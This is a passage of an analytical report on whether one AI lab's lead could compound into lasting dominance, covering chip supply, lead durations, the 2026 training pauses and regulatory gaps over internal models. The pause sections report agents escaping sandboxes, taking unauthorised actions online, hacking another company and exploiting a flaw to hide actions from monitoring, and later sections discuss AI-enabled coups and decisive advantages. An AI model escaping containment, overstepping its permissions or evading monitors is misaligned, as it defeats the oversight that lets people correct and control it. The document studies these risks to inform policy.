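How far Chinese labs fall behind will depend on how many chips they can get. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. Chinese labs can smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and China may eventually make enough of its own. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, had said the gap might be "actually widening".

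Automating AI research could make compute matter more, since a lab with more chips can run more automated researchers. In April 2026, Epoch AI considered the gains from automation perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have a great deal of compute, so this part of the argument applies mainly to the labs behind them. Any of the three can repeat the others' experiments. They also do enough research of their own to overtake one another, and have often done so.

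### How long leads have lasted

GPT-4 held the top place on the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, the longest lead on the index. OpenAI had already used the model internally for six months before the release, so it had GPT-4 for about a year and a half before Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. OpenAI's lead did not compound, but this is weak evidence against the argument, because GPT-4 could do very little AI research.

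Leads have since become much shorter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the second-longest lead, held by o1, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

Those 17 changes include cases where a lab replaced its own leading model with a better one and so kept its lead. Among the record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o1-mini was followed by its o1, then Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro. The model in first place changed four times, but the leading lab changed only twice, from OpenAI to Google and back. Anthropic had no model in first place for well over a year, until Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by one point in June 2026.

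Many of the leads are also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. In one set of Epoch AI's estimates, the plausible range for GPT-5.5 Pro is about 156 to 167. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together as new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody retests it. A one-point lead is too small to show which lab had the better model.

The leaders were still close in September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. Fable scored 165 on the ECI and Astra scored 167, a gap equal to about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace. They tied on the main index of Artificial Analysis (2026), where Astra cost about 40 per cent as much per task as Fable.

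### How far behind the followers are

Followers outside the top three have stayed within months of the leaders. Since 2023, every model to set a new ECI record has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. The table adds more recent estimates of the lag behind the best closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Most of the estimates come from *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its research on the subject.

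| Published | Model and test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best open-weight models, general capability | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, AISI's cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models, questions about assembling furniture | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3, Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

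Most of the rows in the table come from different tests, so the rise in the numbers from top to bottom is not a trend. On general capability, the lag grew by about a month between the two estimates. On cyber tasks, AISI found that the lag shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026.

The lag AISI measured also varies by task. On 70 short cyber tasks, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was new. Followers may therefore be further behind on long, independent work, which is what a lab needs from an automated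 researcher. AISI considers the simulation results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it had fewer simulations.

Public benchmarks probably make followers look closer than they are. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. By that estimate, an apparent lag of four months would be nearly eight. The private results could exaggerate the gap, though, because testers often run Chinese models through outside companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

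A lag in months can also look small when the gap in capability is large. Epoch AI puts open-weight models four months and 8 ECI points behind, but at 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes about seven months. One reason the two measures can differ is that the lag in months is the time since a closed model first reached the follower's score, while the gap in points is the follower's distance from the best closed model of the day. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 had by then reached 60.

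The leader's current lead in time is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's score of 60, which nobody can know in advance. A measured lag in months describes the lead when the leader released the older model that the follower has now matched. If a lab began to pull away, the gap in points would grow first, and the measured lag would grow only after the follower took longer to catch up.

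Followers do not have to match the leader to automate their own research. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, analysts at SemiAnalysis, argued that the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the same coding and agent tasks that had earned Anthropic its revenue. By contrast, they say, nobody used R1 for valuable work. Such models can also be very cheap. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Any lab can download an open-weight model and run it on its own chips, so rivals would still have agents for research even if all the leaders withheld their best models. However, CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable on cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

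### What a widening lead would look like

Almost all of these measurements compare models that developers released, at least to testers. Chan and colleagues warn that research could become highly automated without outsiders seeing it, because labs use the relevant systems internally first. IFP adds that automation could widen the gap between a company's internal models and the ones it sells. Two labs' released models could then perform about equally even if one lab had a much better model internally.

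Most of the record also predates heavy use of AI in research. Nearly all of the 17 changes of leader came before the steep rise in Claude-led work at Anthropic between March and August 2026. Because models take months to develop, even the later changes may involve models developed partly before that rise. The record therefore shows that leads were short when people did most of the research, but not whether they will stay short when AI does most of it.

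If the leader were pulling away, its closest rival would reach each successive score after a longer delay. Suppose the leader reaches three successive ECI scores in January, April and July, and the rival reaches them in March, July and November. The delay has grown from two months to three and then to four. If the rival had reached them in March, June and September, the delay would have stayed at two months. A growing gap in points is not enough to show that the leader is pulling away, because the gap also grows when every lab speeds up.

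A widening lead would have to last for several releases and appear on private tests as well as public ones before it suggested that internal AI was helping the leader. Even then, the leader might have bought more chips, so outsiders would also need to know how much research compute each lab had and when its staff first used a model at each level of capability. Chan and colleagues propose that labs report standard measures of their research automation and progress to governments and independent auditors. If those reports included dates of first internal use, auditors could compare labs without publishing the labs' secrets.

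A few signs of change appeared in the second half of 2026. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, although Epoch AI's data showed no acceleration as of August. In October, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic and OpenAI tied on the Artificial Analysis index in September, but by late November Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was three points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

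Three points is half of what OpenAI gained on that index between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so one good release could reverse the order. OpenAI had also shelved a model and paused some of its training that autumn, which would have slowed it down regardless of what Anthropic did.

A real break would also not be visible yet. If Anthropic kept gaining 28 ECI points a year while its rivals gained 14, it would pull ahead by only 3.5 points in three months, well within the uncertainty of the scores. After six months, the difference would be 7 points and would begin to stand out. A divergence that started in autumn 2026 would therefore become clear in public scores in spring 2027 at the earliest, and later if Anthropic kept its best models to itself.

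## Whether a lead can become permanent

A lab's lead over its rivals is temporary unless, before one of them catches up, the lab uses it to gain something they cannot take back. How long the lead must last depends on what the lab is trying to gain.

A lab wins a market if customers stay with it even after rivals offer equally good models. It could then earn high profits for years, but it would still have to pay taxes, obey courts and buy chips from other companies. Neither rivals nor states could constrain a lab that had what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Evidence that one company could dominate AI sales therefore doesn't show that it could overpower a government.

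In either case, the leader has to finish the decisive step before the follower catches up. Suppose the follower is four months behind. If AI agents can complete the step in two weeks, the leader has plenty of time. If the step requires a factory that takes two years to build, the follower will reach the leader's present capability 20 months before the factory opens and can build one too.

### What the leader would have to do

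The leader could try to buy up compute, which would let it run more automated researchers than a follower with an equally good model. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, or 1.5-fold in four months. Suppose the leader starts with 20 per cent of the stock, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. If it bought half of all new chips for four months, its share would rise to 30 per cent. If it bought every new chip, its share would still be only 46 per cent. After a year, it would have 41 per cent if it bought half of the new chips and 76 per cent if it bought them all. The leader could therefore use compute to turn a short lead into a long one, but it would have to outbid everyone else for much longer than four months. Chip makers also have good reason to keep several customers, since a single buyer could dictate prices.

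The cost of chips is another limit, especially for a lab that does not sell its best model. Cunningham and colleagues cite forthcoming work by the economist Basil Halperin on the possibility that AI companies "run out of GDP", meaning that productivity grows too slowly to support ever larger investments in AI research.

To lock in customers, the leader would have to make it expensive for them to switch to a rival that had caught up. Anthropic does not appear to think it has done this. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports the company's warning to investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Companies list many unlikely risks in such filings, and Anthropic's list ran to about 94 pages. But a company whose customers could not leave would have less reason to worry about falling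 behind.

A leader that designed better chips or robots would have a more durable advantage, but it would still have to manufacture them. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI far better than people might not greatly speed up technological progress, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval all take time. Data centres also need land, electricity and permission. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist, which counted at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Projects cancelled over the previous three years were worth $85 billion. These obstacles also slow the follower, and may protect a leader that has already built its data centres.

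Cyberattacks need no factories, so a leader could carry them out much faster. Chan and colleagues cite Michael Sulmeyer of RAND on the possibility of a state turning a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to. Disabling the armed forces of a major power would be far harder, especially one with nuclear weapons.

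Chan and colleagues think defence could keep pace with attack in mostly digital fields, because AI speeds up both. However, this depends on defenders having models about as good as the attacker's. A lab that keeps its best model entirely to itself denies it to the people who would have to defend against it. Anthropic avoided this problem with Mythos Preview by sharing it with selected defenders.

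Deterrence could also stop a leader from using its advantage to attack. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that the balance between rivals could remain stable if an attack would cause catastrophic harm. They compare this with Kenneth Waltz's argument, which other scholars dispute, that the spread of nuclear weapons made peace more secure.

Finally, the leader could sabotage its competitors' research or get a government to obstruct them. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. This would make a lead last even if the other labs knew how to catch up. But rivals can also obstruct the leader. Chan and colleagues, citing *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also warn that states might take or threaten pre-emptive action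 against a rival that seemed about to gain a decisive lead. This gives a leader a reason to hide how far ahead it is.

### Could a few months be enough?

Stix and colleagues worry most about a lead that nobody outside the lab can see. They argue that if an intelligence explosion took place inside a company, the company could accumulate power without anyone detecting or restraining it, which could disrupt democratic institutions gradually or abruptly. Competitors, courts and legislatures can only respond to power they know about, and a lab that announced and sold its best model would give them some warning.

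According to Chan and colleagues, the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". They suggest that people with privileged or secret access to the best AI could threaten institutions by using it to persuade important decision-makers. In the longer run, governments might automate the work of officials and soldiers, who can now refuse to take part in a seizure of power. For this danger, Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar.

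Cunningham and colleagues add that AI companies with only small differences in technical skill could end up with large differences in power. If progress is fast enough, a lead of a few months could be a very large gap in capability. They also suggest that political elites could gain a temporary surge of power and use it to capture institutions. A temporary lead could then have permanent effects, because a rival's equally good model would not automatically undo a takeover of the courts or the army.

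None of these three papers estimates how large a gap would be enough, or how many months the leader would need. They describe what could happen without showing that it is likely. The danger also comes partly from governments, which already control armies and police. A lab would need officials to cooperate, or would have to wait until the state had automated their jobs, and governments usually adopt new technology slowly.

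Katja Grace and Paul Christiano's doubts about Bostrom's argument apply here too, since any one lab is small compared with the rest of the world, which is also improving. Chan and colleagues also give two reasons to doubt their own warning. AI may become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. Capabilities may also spread quickly enough to preserve existing checks on power, and they cite Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag for open models.

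These doubts are more convincing about world domination than about more limited harm. Four months is probably too short to build an industrial base larger than everyone else's, but it could be long enough to steal secrets or influence an important decision. Competitors would then catch up in technology as AI spread, but that would not undo what the leader had done.

A leader would also have to trust its own AI with secret, irreversible work. In 2026 the leading labs found that they could not always make their agents stay within their instructions, and slowed down partly for that reason.

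### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training in August. The company said the pause lasted two weeks and affected reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

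Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had temporarily stopped some reinforcement learning after its agents took unauthorised action on the internet. Anthropic said it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, pointed out that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if people followed its safety rules.

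OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This pause went further than the one in August. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that it resumed both reinforcement learning and "internal inference of our frontier models" on 1 October. So OpenAI's researchers had to work without their best AI agents for 11 days.

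During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, had separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

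Between these pauses, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that labs let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic could commit only to the first proposal by itself, and did. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised to accept outside evaluators too. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. A lab that slows down to match its competitors needs a way to know that they have slowed down too, and Chan and colleagues recommend that governments prepare tools to verify agreements to slow down.

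On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights better and make its behaviour more reliable. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this very substantial in a race where American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic's stock market filing in October had already disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month for security reasons, which may be the same delay.

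The company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to competitive pressure. At the recent pace of 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), 14 days of progress is about 0.6 points. If each point adds 3 to 9 per cent to research effort, as estimated earlier, the wait reduces Anthropic's research effort by 2 to 5 per cent. A 90-day wait would reduce it by roughly 10 to 30 per cent.

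The 14-day rule would matter much more if progress sped up. At ten times today's pace, labs would make in two weeks the progress that now takes 20. The rule also sets a minimum for Ord's generation time, so Anthropic's capabilities could not reach infinity in a finite time while the company followed the rule.

However, the rule does little to help rivals. UNN also reports that Anthropic had recently suspended public releases of new frontier models. If Anthropic starts using a model for research after two weeks but does not sell it for months, its researchers have a tool that competitors lack.

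### Did the pauses cost the labs their position?

OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If its progress had stopped completely then, it would have lost about one ECI point, which is too little to detect. OpenAI led on the ECI in early September, after the first pause, and Anthropic was ahead on the Artificial Analysis index by late November. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably mattered more than the pauses, because it delayed OpenAI's next flagship model. Anthropic moved ahead even though it had also paused some training in the summer.

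Anthropic's delay to pretraining could set it back more. Six weeks of progress is about 1.7 ECI points, close to the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's best released models in September. But the company can use the time to improve its methods. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, a run that starts six weeks later can use methods about 14 per cent more efficient. The gain may be smaller because Anthropic moved staff to safety and monitoring, where they helped fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities. Any effect on Anthropic's position would appear only when the labs release their next models.

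Both of OpenAI's pauses have ended. Anthropic's delay was still in progress at the end of November, and Amodei said the company would extend it if safety and security were not good enough by January.

The pauses show that leading labs will sometimes give up a few weeks of progress, but none was long enough to test whether a lab would give up a lead it considered decisive.

### What the law lets outsiders see

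A government can restrain a leading lab only if it knows what the lab has. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how American and European laws treat models that companies use internally. The table summarises its findings on the three main laws as they stood in January 2026.

| Law | Does it cover internal use? | What authorities receive | What they do not receive |
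|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but "extensive" use has no definition | Confidential summaries of risk every three months, and incident reports within 15 days | The test data behind the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same gap, for models with a link to New York | The same summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a register of developers | The test data, or a list of each developer's internal models |
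| EU AI Act | Probably | A general description of the company's safety process, and reports of serious incidents | Detailed reports on a model before it goes on the market |

California and New York require large developers to assess whether internal use could lead to a catastrophe, including through a model that evades human oversight. Neither state has an independent way to check the summaries that companies send. California also protects employees who report dangers, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's law, the RAISE Act. WXXI News reports that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

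It is less certain that the EU AI Act applies to in-house models at all. Kwon and Casper think it usually does, because it covers systems a company puts into service "for own use". The Act exempts AI built solely for scientific research, but they argue that a company using AI to develop commercial models should not qualify. Pistillo (2026) examines the arguments on both sides in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* and considers the question open.

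The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a proposed American federal law, would let the Department of Energy demand a model's code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know which company to ask. The Act's ban on deployment would apply only when a model left the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper warn that a company could run a very capable internal model for years without the government finding out.

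Internal models can also change between reports. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to more of its systems. By March the model may be much more capable, but if the company considers each change too small to matter, it need not report any of them before the next quarterly summary. A regulator could first hear of an important advance after most of a four-month lead had passed. The summaries also concern catastrophic risk, so a lab could follow these laws fully without revealing how much its models speed up its work or how far ahead of its rivals it is.

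### Indicators that could show a lead

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures that would reveal more. Some track how much research AI does, for example by looking at how a company divides its compute among activities, how its researchers spend their time, and how much the company spends on compute compared with staff. Others track the speed of progress, such as how much less compute the company needs each year to reach the same test scores. The rest mainly concern human control, including which actions AI may take without approval, how often it tries to sabotage research, and how often its mistakes get past reviewers.

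The measures are more useful together than separately. If a larger share of a lab's compute went to internal AI agents, that would show the lab was using them more, but not that they were helping. If the lab also needed much less compute than before to reach the same scores, it would be more likely that the agents were speeding up progress. If compute made up a growing share of the lab's spending, that could mean either that AI was replacing researchers or that the lab had bought more chips for training.

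Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect commercial secrets and could show whether AI research was accelerating across the industry. But they could not show whether one lab was pulling away, because a large gain at the leading lab could produce the same total as smaller gains at every lab. To detect a widening lead, a government or auditor would need separate figures for each company, measured in the same way.

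Officials would also have to decide how to act on the figures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither the proposed measures nor those Anthropic has published come with a threshold at which a company must slow down. Anthropic's figures also don't show whether its staff still understand the research their AI does. Without a threshold agreed in advance, a regulator who saw one lab pulling away would have to decide how to respond in the few months when a response could still make a difference.
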